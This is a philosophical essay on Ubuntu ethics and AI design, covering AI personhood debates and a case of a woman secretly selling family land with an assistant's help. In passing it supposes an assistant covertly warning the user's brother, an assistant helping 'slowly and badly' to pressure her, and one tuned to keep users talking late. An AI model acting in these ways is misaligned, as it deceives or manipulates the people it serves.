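The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, who worked in Britain, proposed a different starting point, which they called team reasoning. Each player asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what you will probably do?", and then does their part. Both choosing High is plainly the best of the four possible combinations for the pair, so each chooses High without first guessing what the other will do. Team reasoning is not African in origin, and it does not support any claim about what Ubuntu societies have believed.

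Thinking as a "we" does fit the identity half of Metz's theory, and it can solve the Hi-Lo problem, which concern for the other person does not. Edelman and colleagues say that models of individual preference miss people's ability to reason as group members, and they warn that AI agents trained only to optimize individual preferences may fail to cooperate. A developer who controls both agents could program them to choose High. Coordination is harder when two assistants from different companies must agree on a meeting time or a delivery route for people who have never met.

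Team reasoning is consistent with the maximizing claim, because the team can maximize its payoff instead of each member maximizing their own. It doesn't by itself provide solidarity with people outside the team, or even within it. Two shopkeepers who ask "What should we do?" may decide to fix prices. Someone who reasons as "we" with a partner who doesn't can lose badly in games where the partner gains by cheating, so Sugden ties team reasoning to some assurance that the others are reasoning in the same way.

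### Woodard's defence of the common good

A maximizer could also agree with Metz about Palesa by assessing rules instead of single acts. Woodard develops this approach in defending Kwame Gyekye's ethic of the common good. Gyekye held that right action promotes the goods that every human being needs, within the limits of individual rights. He denied that the common good is the sum of individuals' preferences. Metz objects that such a theory can't explain several of the African judgments he starts from, such as that it is wrong to create wealth from selfish motives or to fail to greet people, which rarely leaves anyone's needs unmet.

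Woodard replies that friendly relationships are a powerful cause of well-being, so a community that wants everyone to live well has reason to maintain practices that sustain them. Greeting an elder, for example, is part of a practice of respect. Your reason for greeting her is to take part in the practice, not to raise her well-being slightly. But the practice is worth having because people live better with it, and if it made them worse off, they would have reason to change it. A rule against betraying friends works in the same way. If people traded each other's secrets for new friends, they would soon have few friends, so Nomsa should keep quiet even if telling would produce one more friendship this time.

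Metz had already considered theories of this kind, and thinks they leave out the respect that greeting shows. He also says that nobody in the African philosophical literature has proposed one. Woodard defers to specialists on the history, but notes that when Gyekye asked Akan people in Ghana what "good" means, they listed habits and patterns of behaviour as well as single deeds. Metz's own account of identity also resembles a collective pursuit of good results. In one of Woodard's examples, perhaps no individual has a duty to befriend a particular lonely man, but a town fails him if nobody does.

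Woodard also presses Metz on the difference between good and bad relationships. If the capacity to relate has the highest value, we need a reason to use it for a loving marriage and not for a miserable one in which both partners are loyal and neither can leave. The obvious reason, that the miserable marriage is bad for the partners, explains duties by the value of results, which Metz wants to avoid. Kant uses the categorical imperative to exclude bad aims, and Woodard asks what plays that role in Metz's theory. Metz could perhaps say that people who make each other miserable aren't showing solidarity, since solidarity involves improving the other's condition. That would exclude cruel or neglectful relationships, but less clearly one in which two people sincerely try to help each other and always make things worse.

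For AI, the rule-based approach is the strongest form of the preference-based view. A developer has to judge an assistant's policy rather than a single case, as with software that runs on a million cars. If the policy allowed indiscretion, millions of people would learn not to confide in anyone who uses the assistant, and a developer who counted their preferences properly would reject it. But if people gradually stopped minding, this case against the policy would weaken, whereas Metz would still object on behalf of the person whose confidence was broken.

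### What would settle the question

Part of the disagreement is factual, and researchers could test it by building two assistants from the same model. They would train one on users' own comparisons, including users' concern for others, and assess it as a policy over many conversations. They would train the other on comparisons by raters who ask which answer shows more identity and solidarity with everybody involved. They would then test both on situations like Nomsa's that were not in the training data, and months later ask users and their friends and relatives how things had gone. If the assistants behaved alike, developers could choose the cheaper one. If the friends and relatives did better with the second assistant and the users did no worse, preference-based design would have missed something that matters.

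The raters would first have to show that they can apply Metz's terms consistently. If two raters agree about solidarity no more often than Smart and colleagues' scorers agreed about individual and collective values, developers could neither train the second assistant reliably nor check it, and preferences would keep their main practical advantage.

Both sides would also have to write down their predictions beforehand. Otherwise, a defender of preferences could explain away an unfavorable result by saying that people turned out to prefer the relational assistant, and a defender of Ubuntu could do so by saying that the raters had misunderstood solidarity.

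If the two assistants always acted alike, the only question left would be about their reasons. Palesa would mind if she learned that Nomsa had kept her secret to avoid a penalty. Whether she should mind the same thing in an assistant depends on whether a machine can do anything for her sake.

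## Can an AI take part in a communal relationship?

An assistant could keep Palesa's secret for her sake only if it could care about her. Mutual recognition requires more, since each party has to treat the other as a person who matters and can respond in kind. But an AI system that doesn't recognize anyone in this way can still change how people treat each other, so it helps to separate the roles AI might play.

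A subject of a communal relationship thinks of herself and others as "we" and helps them for their own sake. An object is a being that others can relate to in this way. A go-between affects how other people relate to one another, as an interpreter or a telephone line does. An adult can play all three roles, while a newborn baby can be an object but not yet a subject, and a telephone line can only be a go-between.

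In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, Metz (2011) bases moral standing on the capacities to be a subject and an object of communal relationships. A being can be an object if ordinary people could include it in a "we", take up its goals, feel for it, and make things go better or worse for it, even if it doesn't respond. A telephone line can't be an object because it has no goals and nothing can be good or bad for it.

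### Planning a funeral with an assistant

Suppose Lindiwe's father has died, and she plans the funeral with an AI assistant. It writes "We have five days, so let's start with the caterer", draws up a budget, and notices that she has booked the hall for the wrong date. It says it is sorry for her loss and suggests she get some sleep. A cousin who did all this would be a subject in Metz's sense.

The assistant only appears to meet the condition of a shared "we". Language models learn from text in which people who work together write "we", so the assistant's use of the word is poor evidence that it feels it belongs. When the cousin says "we", he takes a side. He would be hurt if Lindiwe held the funeral without him, and he could hardly help her brother sue her over their father's house. The assistant can write "we" to Lindiwe and, in a separate conversation, to her brother, while helping each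 of them prepare a case against the other.

The assistant comes closest to meeting the condition of cooperation. It fits each step to what Lindiwe has already done and changes the plan when she changes her mind. But it took its goal from her request, and would have helped her cancel the funeral just as readily. Under Metz's later, stricter definition of shared identity, the assistant also only appears to cooperate unless it cares about her.

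The assistant's help is real, since Lindiwe now has the hall on the right day. It is less clear whether it helps for her sake, because solidarity includes sympathy, which for Metz means feeling good when someone's life goes well and bad when it goes badly. Being trained to sound kind doesn't rule out sympathy, though this is a common argument against it. Natural selection shaped parents to love their children, and they do love them. A stronger reason for doubt is that the assistant's kindness depends on what its developers rewarded. If they had rewarded long conversations, it might have offered the same condolences and then kept Lindiwe talking past midnight. Nobody has shown that today's assistants feel anything when a user suffers, and their own statements are weak evidence, since they learned to describe feelings from people who have them.

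Lindiwe may become attached to the assistant, but her attachment does not make it an object in Metz's sense. He compares how well people could identify with different beings if they had full information about them. So a pleasant voice and a face would not raise the assistant's standing if people who understood the system found that they could do nothing to benefit it.

### Wareham's argument that an AI could be a person

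Wareham (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, does not claim that any existing system is a subject. He asks how we should treat one that consistently behaved like a subject. By "person" he means a being with the full moral standing that we normally give human beings, and he sets aside the acquired personhood that Menkiti described. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

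1. A being that can be both a subject and an object of communal relationships with human beings is a person.
2. An artificial being might one day give every appearance of being a subject.
3. We should then accept that it is one.
4. Human beings could relate to it as an object.
5. Therefore an AI could be a person, even on a theory as centred on human beings as Metz's.

Some African philosophers would reject the first premise, because they hold that only human beings can be persons. Wareham finds this arbitrary. If being human were all that mattered, letting a healthy person die would be no worse than letting a baby born without a brain die.

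For the second premise, Wareham points to attempts to copy the human brain in a computer, especially the European Union's Human Brain Project. That project ended in 2023 without producing an artificial mind, but his argument requires only that one be possible.

The argument depends most on its third premise. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle have argued that a computer could produce all the right words without understanding any of them, and a critic can likewise argue that an AI could act as if it cared without caring. Wareham replies that it is worse to deny standing to a being that has it than to grant it to one that doesn't. Societies that refused to treat enslaved people and women as equals did far more harm than the ancient Egyptians did by revering cats. He also thinks a perfect fake is impossible in practice, citing the philosopher Mark Bedau, who says that an unthinking device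 would have to store more pieces of information than there are particles in the universe to pass as human in conversation.

Bedau's point holds for a machine that looks up a stored reply to everything anyone might say. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁵, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible strings of just 25 words, while the observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms. But language models calculate their replies instead of storing them, and a model that converses fluently fits on ordinary computer hardware. The impossibility of the giant table therefore does not show that a fluent machine must understand or care.

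The argument from the consequences of mistakes is better, but it works best when granting standing takes little away from others, as with reverence for cats. If we regarded switching off a chatbot as killing it, a company could refuse to withdraw a harmful product by claiming to protect a life. A hospital short of electricity might have to weigh its patients against its software. Mistakes in both directions could then lead to human deaths, and we would need to estimate how likely the system is to be a subject.

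Wareham supports the fourth premise by pointing to audiences' sympathy for fictional machines, such as the robot in the film *Chappie* and Maeve in the television series *Westworld*. But a human actor plays Maeve, and viewers know from the story that she suffers, so their sympathy shows little about how they would respond to a real machine whose feelings were in doubt. It does support the narrower claim Wareham needs, which is that people could identify with a machine they believed to be a subject. He adds that researchers who might create such beings should say how they would welcome them into human communities.

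### Standing without feeling

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, drop the requirement that a person must feel, and make their case with robots from two novels. Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is an "artificial friend" who keeps a sick girl called Josie company and becomes close to her family. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is conscious and brilliant, and lives with a couple, Charlie and Miranda. He reports Miranda to the police for a lie she told in court to convict a rapist, and gives away the money he has earned for the couple, leaving them broke. Miranda goes to prison, the couple risk losing the chance to adopt a small boy, and Charlie attacks Adam with a hammer.

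Jecker and colleagues hold that someone is a person in the Ubuntu sense if and only if they can commune with human beings and show virtues such as loyalty, kindness and generosity towards them. On this view, Klara is a person because she meets both conditions, whether or not she feels anything. Adam is not a person, although he is conscious and intelligent. They think a Kantian would instead count Adam as a person because he reasons about morality, and a utilitarian would do so because he can suffer.

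Metz would reject the claim that virtues don't require feeling. On his view, if Klara feels nothing, she doesn't help Josie out of sympathy, so she doesn't show solidarity. Jecker and colleagues reply that African communities recognize duties to ancestors, who are not sentient. But many people who honour their ancestors believe that the ancestors notice what the living do, so this is a doubtful example of duties to beings without experience. Klara is a doubtful example too, because she narrates Ishiguro's novel and shares her hopes and worries throughout. It is hard to set these aside when judging whether she would still be a person without them.

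The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon thinks Adam was right to report a crime, and that an ethic that refuses to call him a person must be deeply wrong. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *Two Steps Forward*, answer that Adam betrayed the people who had taken him in, and gave them no chance to discuss what he was about to do. They also say that Miranda lied partly because the man had murdered her friend and might do so again. Their first paper says that the friend killed herself, which weakens that defence. Their point about discussion is stronger, since Adam could have told Miranda what he knew and given her time to confess. But it seems harsh to deny him personhood for how he acted when many honest witnesses have done the same.

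Jecker and colleagues also argue that, other things being equal, if people can save only one, they should save a human being before a robot, even one better at relationships than any human. They base this preference on our ties to other human beings, and say that an alien without such ties might reasonably choose differently. But they would save the robot Klara before Adolf Hitler, because they consider her a person and think his conduct means he is not one. Wareham had written that, as far as he knew, nobody made basic moral entitlements depend on moral excellence. Jecker and colleagues come close to doing so, though they insist that Hitler would still count morally as a human being. Metz's theory protects wrongdoers better, because a murderer keeps the capacity that gives him dignity.

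Jecker and colleagues' evidence from real machines concerns people's attachment to them. American soldiers in Iraq gave medals to PackBots, the robots that defused bombs for them, and held funerals for destroyed ones. They still sent the robots into danger in place of people. The soldiers' grief was sincere, but a PackBot is a tracked vehicle that a soldier steers from a distance, so it showed no loyalty. The robots fit the role of go-between better, since they spared soldiers' lives and gave a unit something to mourn together. Jecker and colleagues accept that "today's robots are not like Klara", so their theory gives no present chatbot the standing of a person.

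### Could a machine grow into personhood?

On Menkiti's view, a human being becomes a person over time by taking part in the life of a community. In *Artificial Selfhood and Communal Becoming*, a master's research report at the University of the Witwatersrand, Tjabane (2025) asks whether an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a person in this way. Tjabane defines AGI as a hypothetical machine with capabilities equal to human intelligence, and tests it against four requirements drawn from Menkiti.

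A person belongs to a community and puts its good first. Tjabane thinks an AGI could do this if its developers programmed it to. A person must also earn personhood through duties and rites. An AGI with a suitable body might perform some of them, but Tjabane doubts that it could choose freely between right and wrong or acquire virtues such as temperance. Personhood also deepens with age, and an AGI doesn't become wise just by receiving new data and better hardware. Lastly, a person has a spiritual link to ancestors and descendants, but Tjabane sees no sign of such a link between an AGI and the models that came before it.

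Tjabane concludes that an AGI could become a person in Menkiti's sense only if developers built communal ethics into it and African philosophers stopped requiring a person to have biological descent and a spiritual life of their own. The AGI could then contribute by storing oral histories or helping with rituals. Tjabane also suggests that it could perform the circumcisions at Xhosa initiations, where boys suffer injuries and some die.

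A follower of Menkiti could object that this proposal changes the test so that the machine can pass. Tjabane also applies the requirement of community loosely, because a machine can serve a village as its developers intended without becoming a member of it. A machine that the villagers named, corrected and came to rely on over decades would have a better claim to membership. Menkiti's emphasis on incorporation leaves more room for that claim than Tjabane allows, though the requirement of ancestors would still exclude the machine.

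An AGI's failure to pass Menkiti's test would not settle how people should treat it, since a newborn baby also fails the test. Wareham's question about basic moral standing would remain open even if Tjabane's answer were final.

Chimakonam (2024), in *The ethics at the intersection of artificial intelligence and transhumanism*, worries that machines with moral abilities far beyond ours might fail to recognize human beings as moral agents and treat them as moral patients, who receive moral treatment without having a say. Suppose a machine looked after a village perfectly but never asked the villagers to decide or contribute anything. They would be objects of its care without taking part in the relationship as subjects. In Metz's terms, they would lack the chance to give, which he regards as the worst part of poverty.

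### Friedman on robots that replace people

Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, argues that people become more fully human, in the moral sense, through humane relations with other human beings. Such relations involve human equality, reciprocity and solidarity, and nobody can have them with a present-day robot. Her example is Chuck, a Texan in the 2019 documentary *Hi, AI*, who takes a humanoid robot called Harmony on a road trip and treats it as a romantic partner. On her account, Chuck cannot become more fully human through this relationship.

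Friedman turns this into a moral objection by adding that time for relationships is limited, a point she takes from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. Hours with a robot can therefore replace hours with people. Ubuntu includes a duty to become more fully human, so a robot that takes someone away from other people gets in the way of that duty. Friedman is concerned about particular individuals who come to see much less of other people, and does not predict a world overrun by robots.

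Friedman sometimes defends the claim about robots too easily. If "human equality" means equality with a member of our species, robots fail by definition, and Wareham would call that arbitrary. Friedman also notes that people own, buy and sell robots, but ownership proves little about what a being is capable of, since people once owned other people. Her better reason is that today's robots have no feelings, so Chuck's affection goes only one way. Jecker and colleagues would reject this because they don't think care requires inner feeling.

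Even so, a lack of reciprocity can't be the whole problem. A daughter who nurses her unconscious father gets nothing back, and anyone who values Ubuntu would admire her. But her father can benefit from her care. When Chuck brings Harmony a coffee, he may be practising generosity, but nobody benefits except perhaps him. Friedman's premise would be easier to defend if she said that people grow morally by caring for beings whose lives can go better or worse, though that would include dogs and cats too.

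Friedman reports mixed evidence on whether robots crowd out people. Designers built the robot Kaspar to help autistic children become more open to other people, but its team worried that some children would find it more comfortable than people and withdraw. Other researchers found that social robots in a community for older adults prompted residents to talk to each other and drew them into the shared space. Friedman accepts that a robot can help in this way, but argues that the moral growth then comes from the human relationships that follow.

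### Relationships among people as the target

Wareham, Jecker and colleagues, Friedman and Tjabane disagree about what a future machine could be, but none of them claims that any current machine recognizes anybody. For now, a developer who wants to promote communal relationships should therefore promote them among people, with the assistant as a go-between. If there were good evidence that some system was a subject, its own relationships would have to count too.

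Whether an AI can take part in a communal relationship affects what the developer measures. Suppose a man has five friends, then loses touch with two of them because he spends his evenings with three characters in a companion app. His number of friends falls to three if the developer counts only humans, but rises to six if the characters count too. A system trained to raise the second number would learn to befriend users itself, even if they lost human friends as a result.

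Simulated friendship is also a risk when it doesn't take up much time. An assistant can write "I missed you" to a million people in one morning, and anyone who believes it has a false idea of who cares about them. An assistant also never gets tired, needs a favour or has bad news of its own. Friedman cites Piercosma Bisconti's concern that people who get used to sex robots may begin to expect human partners to be always available too. Real friends could similarly begin to seem demanding compared with an assistant. Avoiding these risks doesn't require banning a friendly tone. Lindiwe's assistant could be courteous and considerate without writing as if it were grieving with her.

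Jecker and colleagues share the worry about companies designing robots to predict and change people's behaviour for profit. The sociologist Sherry Turkle warns that such machines offer a substitute for human closeness, but Jecker and colleagues answer that designers can do better. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher who also draws on Ubuntu, adds that a robot's meaning depends on the activities and way of life in which people use it. The same machine may start conversations in one care home and replace visitors in another.

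The hardest case for Friedman's objection is someone with no human company to lose, such as a widow who cannot leave her house and has no visitors. If she talks to a robot every evening, the objection does not apply at first, but it begins to apply if her children hear that she has someone to talk to and decide that they don't need to visit.

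## What an AI aligned to communal harmony would have to do

A developer who wants an assistant to promote communal relationships has to say how it should handle particular requests. Suppose Zanele has inherited farmland from her father. The title deed is in her name alone, so she can legally sell the land, but the family has always treated it as belonging to all three children. Her brother Themba grazes his cattle there, and her sister Busi plans to build a house on it when she retires. Zanele is in debt. She asks an assistant to help her sell the land and hide the sale from Themba and Busi until it has gone through.

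### Three assistants and one piece of land

A preference-satisfying assistant helps Zanele by estimating a price, drafting the advertisement and suggesting showing buyers round while Themba is at work. A good one would first check that she wants this, since she may care about her siblings more than her request suggests. Suppose the sale is worth 60 to Zanele, while Themba loses 35 and Busi loses 10. If she gives her siblings' losses a weight of 0.7, a secret sale is still worth 60 − 0.7 × 45 = 28.5 to her, so she can care about them a good deal and still go ahead.

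A utility-maximizing assistant also counts the buyer, who gains 10, so the secret sale is worth 60 − 35 − 10 + 10 = 25. Suppose that if Zanele told her siblings first, they would either agree to a sale with shared proceeds, worth 50 in total, or block it, leaving everyone no better or worse off. Telling them is then worth 50p, where p is the chance that they agree. If p is 0.4, the assistant helps her keep the secret. If p is 0.6, it urges her to tell them, and if she refuses, it has a reason to warn Themba without her knowledge. A utilitarian who assesses policies instead of single cases would probably object to the secrecy, because parents would stop leaving land in one child's name if assistants routinely helped with such sales.

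Metz does not discuss a case like this, so what follows is an inference from his theory. A secret sale treats Themba and Busi as obstacles to get around, which is close to what Metz calls division. But a harmony-seeking assistant would also owe Zanele solidarity, and her debts are a serious problem. It would therefore ask why she wants secrecy and warn her that she could lose her brother's trust. It would offer to draft a letter to her siblings, find an independent valuer, or work out whether selling part of the land would cover the debt. It would refuse to write a message telling Themba that the surveyors had come about a water pipe, but it would not contact her siblings itself.

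### Where the requirements come from

Published work on Ubuntu and AI is mostly advice for hospitals, researchers and design teams, with little on how a chatbot should answer someone like Zanele. Gwagwa and colleagues begin with a review of AI ethics guidelines, which found that the guidelines converge on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines differ on what the principles mean and how to carry them out. Gwagwa and colleagues propose using Ubuntu to guide how the principles are applied, because it describes the virtues people need, the procedures they should follow and the results they should aim for. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not present a system or an experiment.

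Other papers address narrower problems. *The Ubuntu Way* (Odero, Nderitu and Samuel, 2024) proposes an ethics framework for health research that uses AI. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* (Ferlito, Segers and colleagues, 2024) examines who should answer for medical errors when nobody fully controlled the system. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Mussie, 2026) discusses software that advises doctors, and *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) discusses how developers can earn a community's trust.

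Together with Metz's theory, these proposals suggest seven requirements:

1. The assistant should support relationships among people, not between the user and itself. This is an inference from the lack of evidence that any current system can take part in a relationship.
2. Developers should judge it by what happens to those relationships over time. Mussie asks for repeated evaluation of clinical systems, and extending this to an assistant's everyday answers is an inference.
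3. It should consider everyone whose relationships a request affects, including people outside the conversation. This follows from Metz's theory, and Odero and colleagues ask researchers to do much the same for the communities of the people they study.
4. Its standards should come from the people who live by them, and developers should record whom they consulted. Amugongo and colleagues ask for both.
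5. When a request would damage a relationship, it should point this out, offer an alternative, and refuse to deceive anyone. This is an inference from Metz's rule against treating innocent people in a very unfriendly way.
6. It should not help a family or community to coerce anyone. Mussie asks for safeguards of this kind in medicine.
7. After it causes harm, the people responsible should disclose what happened and repair the damage. Ferlito and colleagues put care for the victim at the centre, and South Africa's experience supplies much of the detail.

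### Judging a relationship over time

A reward model scores one answer at a time. On the day she asks, Zanele would probably give the highest rating to the assistant that helped her sell in secret, but the damage appears months later, when Themba finds a stranger's fence across his pasture.

Amugongo and colleagues criticize a similar mistake in the European Union's guidelines, which treat trustworthiness as a property that a system has if it meets certain standards. They argue that trust is something people do and experience, that it grows or fails over a long relationship, and that using an AI system puts people into indirect relationships with its developers and regulators. They therefore centre their approach on long-term collaboration with communities. Their four principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", roughly openness about a system's purpose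 and design. They show how a development team might apply these in healthcare and education.

Mussie proposes a more definite procedure, a relational impact assessment, which evaluators would repeat as a system became part of everyday practice. It covers trust, doctors' freedom to question the system, patients' autonomy within their families, local knowledge, responsibility, equity, and what Mussie calls moral residue, meaning obligations that a justified decision still leaves unmet. In one of Mussie's examples, software ranks an elderly widow as a low priority for referral from a rural clinic to a distant hospital because her medical risk is moderate. Her doctor knows that the one person who can travel with her is free only for a short time, so a delay may mean she never goes, even if the software's estimate of her risk is accurate.

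The proposal is a sketch that nobody has yet tried, and Mussie does not want evaluators to reduce relationships to a score. This makes the proposal hard to use in training, which needs a number for the system to raise. Such an assessment could help a company decide whether to release or withdraw an assistant, but engineers would still need a simpler measure to train on.

A trial could supply one. Suppose that one in five families who sell inherited land fall out badly within two years, and a developer hopes that a harmony-seeking assistant will reduce this to 15 percent. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 900 families using each assistant. The developer could not judge from single cases, because Zanele and Themba might quarrel over something else. The trial would also have to collect information about siblings who never used the assistant, which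 raises questions of privacy within the family.

If the developer trained the assistant to minimize quarrels, it might learn to help people keep secrets, since a sale that Themba never discovers causes no argument. Under Metz's theory, this would be wrong because Themba would go on believing in a shared life that his sister had abandoned. The trial would therefore have to measure whether family members were open with each other and helped one another, as well as whether they had argued.

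### Whose relationships count

Zanele's request affects more than her own ties with Themba and Busi. They might blame each other for not noticing the sale, and her children might lose touch with their cousins. Odero and colleagues similarly think that a study violates Ubuntu if it harms its participants' community, and that researchers should assess benefit and harm as the community sees them. Their framework also covers effects on the nation and the environment, such as electronic waste.

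For an assistant, this could extend without limit, because almost any sale of land affects somebody. Under a workable rule, the assistant would give most attention to people whose reasonable expectations the request would defeat. Themba and Busi expected a say because the family had treated the land as shared for years, while a neighbour who likes the view had no such expectation. The claims of the buyer and others outside the family raise a separate problem.

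Taking a relationship into account doesn't always mean preserving it. If Themba has controlled Zanele's money and movements since their father died, he may talk constantly about "our family" without showing her any solidarity. On Metz's account, she would have no duty to strengthen that kind of identity, and selling the land and moving away could be right even if it broke up the family.

The assistant, however, has only Zanele's side of the story. It doesn't know Themba, or whether the family really treated the land as shared. A cousin who heard the same request could call Busi, or remember what the father had said. Because the assistant knows so little, it has strong reason to ask questions rather than pass judgment on the family.

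### How to learn a community's standards

Kwasi Wiredu's essay "Democracy and Consensus in African Traditional Politics" (1995) suggests a way to decide what counts as a fair sale of family land. It describes how the Ashanti of Ghana governed their towns. Each lineage chose a head, usually a senior member known for good judgment, who sat on a council with the chief. The council talked until its members agreed, without voting.

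Wiredu prefers this to majority rule because people who lose a vote have formal representation, since somebody spoke for them, but lack substantive representation, since the decision doesn't reflect their will. Consensus, as he understands it, requires the council to agree on what to do, though members may still think another plan would be better. Zanele's family could follow this method without settling whose land it really is. They might agree that she will sell a third to pay her debts and put the rest in all three names.

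Wiredu thought that talking could achieve this because people's deepest interests coincide. He used the Ashanti image of a crocodile with two heads and one stomach, whose heads fight over food that will nourish them both.

The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze replied to Wiredu in "Democracy or Consensus?" (1997). He doubted Wiredu's view that chiefs and councils had owed their authority mainly to good arguments. He thought shared beliefs about the ancestors had supported it too, so a society that no longer holds those beliefs needs other reasons to accept a council's decision. Eze also denied that people's interests always coincide, because some people want to dominate others. He saw democracy as a set of fair procedures for disagreeing, which may or may not end in agreement.

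The land dispute shows why Eze's objection matters. Suppose Zanele pays 2,000 rand a month in interest on her debts, while Themba grazes his cattle for free. A unanimity rule gives both of them a veto, but until the family agrees, she gets poorer and he loses nothing, so he can wait for her to accept his terms. A family that decides by consensus therefore needs to settle in advance what happens if talks fail, perhaps by agreeing to bring in a neutral mediator after three months.

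A developer would face the same difficulty with a whole community. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in Zanele's district say an owner must tell her siblings before selling, and 40 say she may keep quiet. A system trained on the majority's answers would always require her to tell them. Someone following Wiredu would look for a rule that both groups could live with, such as letting the assistant help with the sale but never lie to the family. A developer could adopt such a rule and also do what someone following Eze would do, which is to publish the 60–40 split and give people a way to challenge the rule later.

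Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025) provide a little evidence on how far such views differ. For *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, they surveyed 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and worked with AI or studied it. The respondents overwhelmingly agreed that one must always consider one's family, neighbours and colleagues, but they divided over whether people may do what they want in life without considering how their community might judge them. Among the Namibians, 55 percent agreed that they may, as did 53 percent of the South Africans, while 83 percent of the Zambians and 60 percent of the Ethiopians disagreed. Many people who accept a duty to consider Themba might therefore still think that the decision belongs to Zanele, and a developer could not use one set of "African values" for all the respondents.

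The national percentages are weak evidence that countries differ. The comparison covers ten countries with more than about five respondents each, and the result was only just significant (p = 0.039). The survey had 36 questions, so some differences will look significant by chance. The statement also combines two claims, and someone might accept the right but still think that one should listen to the neighbours. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited mainly through two workshops, in Namibia and Ghana, and asked their questions in English. Nine in ten respondents had university degrees, so we can learn little from the survey about what farming families think of secret land sales.

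The survey was mainly about trust, and its findings on trust support judging AI by its relationships. When respondents described trust in their own words, many mentioned goodwill, loyalty and honesty as well as reliability, and several said that trust is mutual or takes time to earn. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 would trust the medical AI systems described in the survey, compared with 16 of the 46 who had moved to other continents. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that people who had stayed in their own country may have pictured a doctor they knew, while those abroad may have known more about racial discrimination in medicine.

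Other proposals concern whom to consult. Gwagwa and colleagues draw on United Nations workshops in Ghana and Tunisia, which Gwagwa attended. Participants wanted African countries to define their own values before adopting AI, so that rules would fit local cultures and religions. Mussie would choose participants case by case, according to how exposed they are to the risk, what they know and whether including them would reinforce someone's domination. Religious leaders might belong in a discussion of end-of-life care in one place but not in another. For land sales, this would mean consulting elders, but also indebted owners and women who have lost land to relatives.

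Odero and colleagues also recommend adding community or group consent to individual consent in health research. This works for a study of a village, because both the village and each participant can refuse. But if an assistant treated family consent as a condition for selling land, it would give Themba a veto he does not legally have.

### When a request would damage a relationship

An assistant that promotes harmony can easily become paternalistic, overruling people for their own good. Zanele is an adult, the land is legally hers, and she may have thought about this sale for years. A friend might bring up her siblings once and then drop it. An assistant that brought them up in every conversation, or helped slowly and badly until she gave in, would be manipulating her.

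The secrecy may also protect her. Suppose Themba has beaten her before and has threatened to do it again if she sells. Helping her write him a letter could then get her hurt. The assistant might learn this by asking, but many people will not tell a piece of software that their brother is violent. If 20 of every 100 users who want a secret sale are afraid of a relative, and half of them won't say so, an assistant that refuses to help without disclosure will turn away ten frightened people, while the 80 who are not afraid can usually find an estate agent.

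A community's standards can themselves be unjust. Under the customary rule of male primogeniture, a black South African's property passed to his nearest senior male relative, so a daughter like Zanele would have inherited nothing. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2004. A family that still believes in it may regard her deed as a mistake, and an assistant that deferred to the family would help them undo a right she has only recently gained. In interviews about older people's medical care in Ethiopia, Mussie and colleagues found that a family's wishes could outweigh both the patient's preferences and the doctor's advice. An assistant that copied local practice there would learn to let families overrule patients.

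A defender of Metz's theory can answer that none of this is harmony, because a brother who uses threats shows ill-will and a rule that disinherits daughters does not treat them as equal partners. That answer is fair to the theory, but it does not show the assistant how to tell from a few messages whether a family is loving or threatening.

Under a safer policy, the assistant would ask once why Zanele wants secrecy, state its concern once, and then help with everything lawful except deception. It would draft the advertisement and explain the contract without requiring her to tell anyone. It would still refuse to write the false message about the water pipe. A person in real danger might need even that, though, and a good assistant would then make an exception and direct her to people who can protect her.

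With these limits, the harmony-seeking assistant behaves much like the one Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, which helps its user within the standards of its role and refuses to harm others. It differs mainly in that it offers to involve the siblings without Zanele asking, and is judged later by how the family got on. If its developers also let it withhold lawful help, it will differ more, but only because it will then overrule her.

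### Repair after harm

Ubuntu's best-known connection with repair is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which Parliament provided for in 1995 and which began public hearings in 1996. About 21,000 people gave statements about killings, torture, abductions and severe ill-treatment committed between 1960 and 1994. Tutu, its chairman, described its aim as restorative justice, which tries to heal the damage to victims, offenders and their relationships instead of only punishing the offender.

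People who had committed such acts for political reasons could apply individually for amnesty. They had to disclose everything relevant but did not have to apologize. Of 7,112 applicants, 849 received amnesty. Amnesty also protected them against civil claims, and relatives of murdered activists, including the family of Steve Biko, went to court to defend their right to sue. In 1996 the Constitutional Court upheld the law, partly because many families might never have learned what happened without the incentive of amnesty.

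Victims did worse than perpetrators in one important respect, because amnesty took effect as soon as the commission granted it, while reparations depended on the government. The commission recommended paying each victim roughly 20,000 rand a year for six years, but in 2003 the government decided on a single payment of 30,000 rand.

AI ethicists have discussed repair mainly in medicine. Ferlito and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than human doctors classifies it as benign, so she doesn't order a biopsy, and the patient dies. She followed good evidence, and the developers could not have predicted this particular error. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap because someone has been seriously harmed and nobody seems to deserve the blame.

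Ferlito and colleagues propose a collective, forward-looking responsibility. Developers, companies, doctors, regulators, governments and others would share the tasks of caring for the victim, finding out why the error happened and preventing another. Each would act without waiting for someone to prove fault. Community involvement could also help victims be heard when nobody accepts responsibility for an error.

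This is a better response to the patient's family than an argument about who was in control. But Ferlito and colleagues concede that it could place a very heavy burden on people, and that philosophers dispute whether a group can be a moral agent. They also don't say how much each party owes, and their list of responsible parties includes patients and civilians as well as technology companies. A company could use such a list to shift some of the responsibility for its own mistakes onto others. The philosopher Peter Königs, whom they discuss, points out that if someone's negligence caused the harm, that person is to blame and there is no responsibility gap. Mussie adds that responsibility tends to fall on local doctors while foreign companies keep control of the design, and wants each party's accountability to match its authority.

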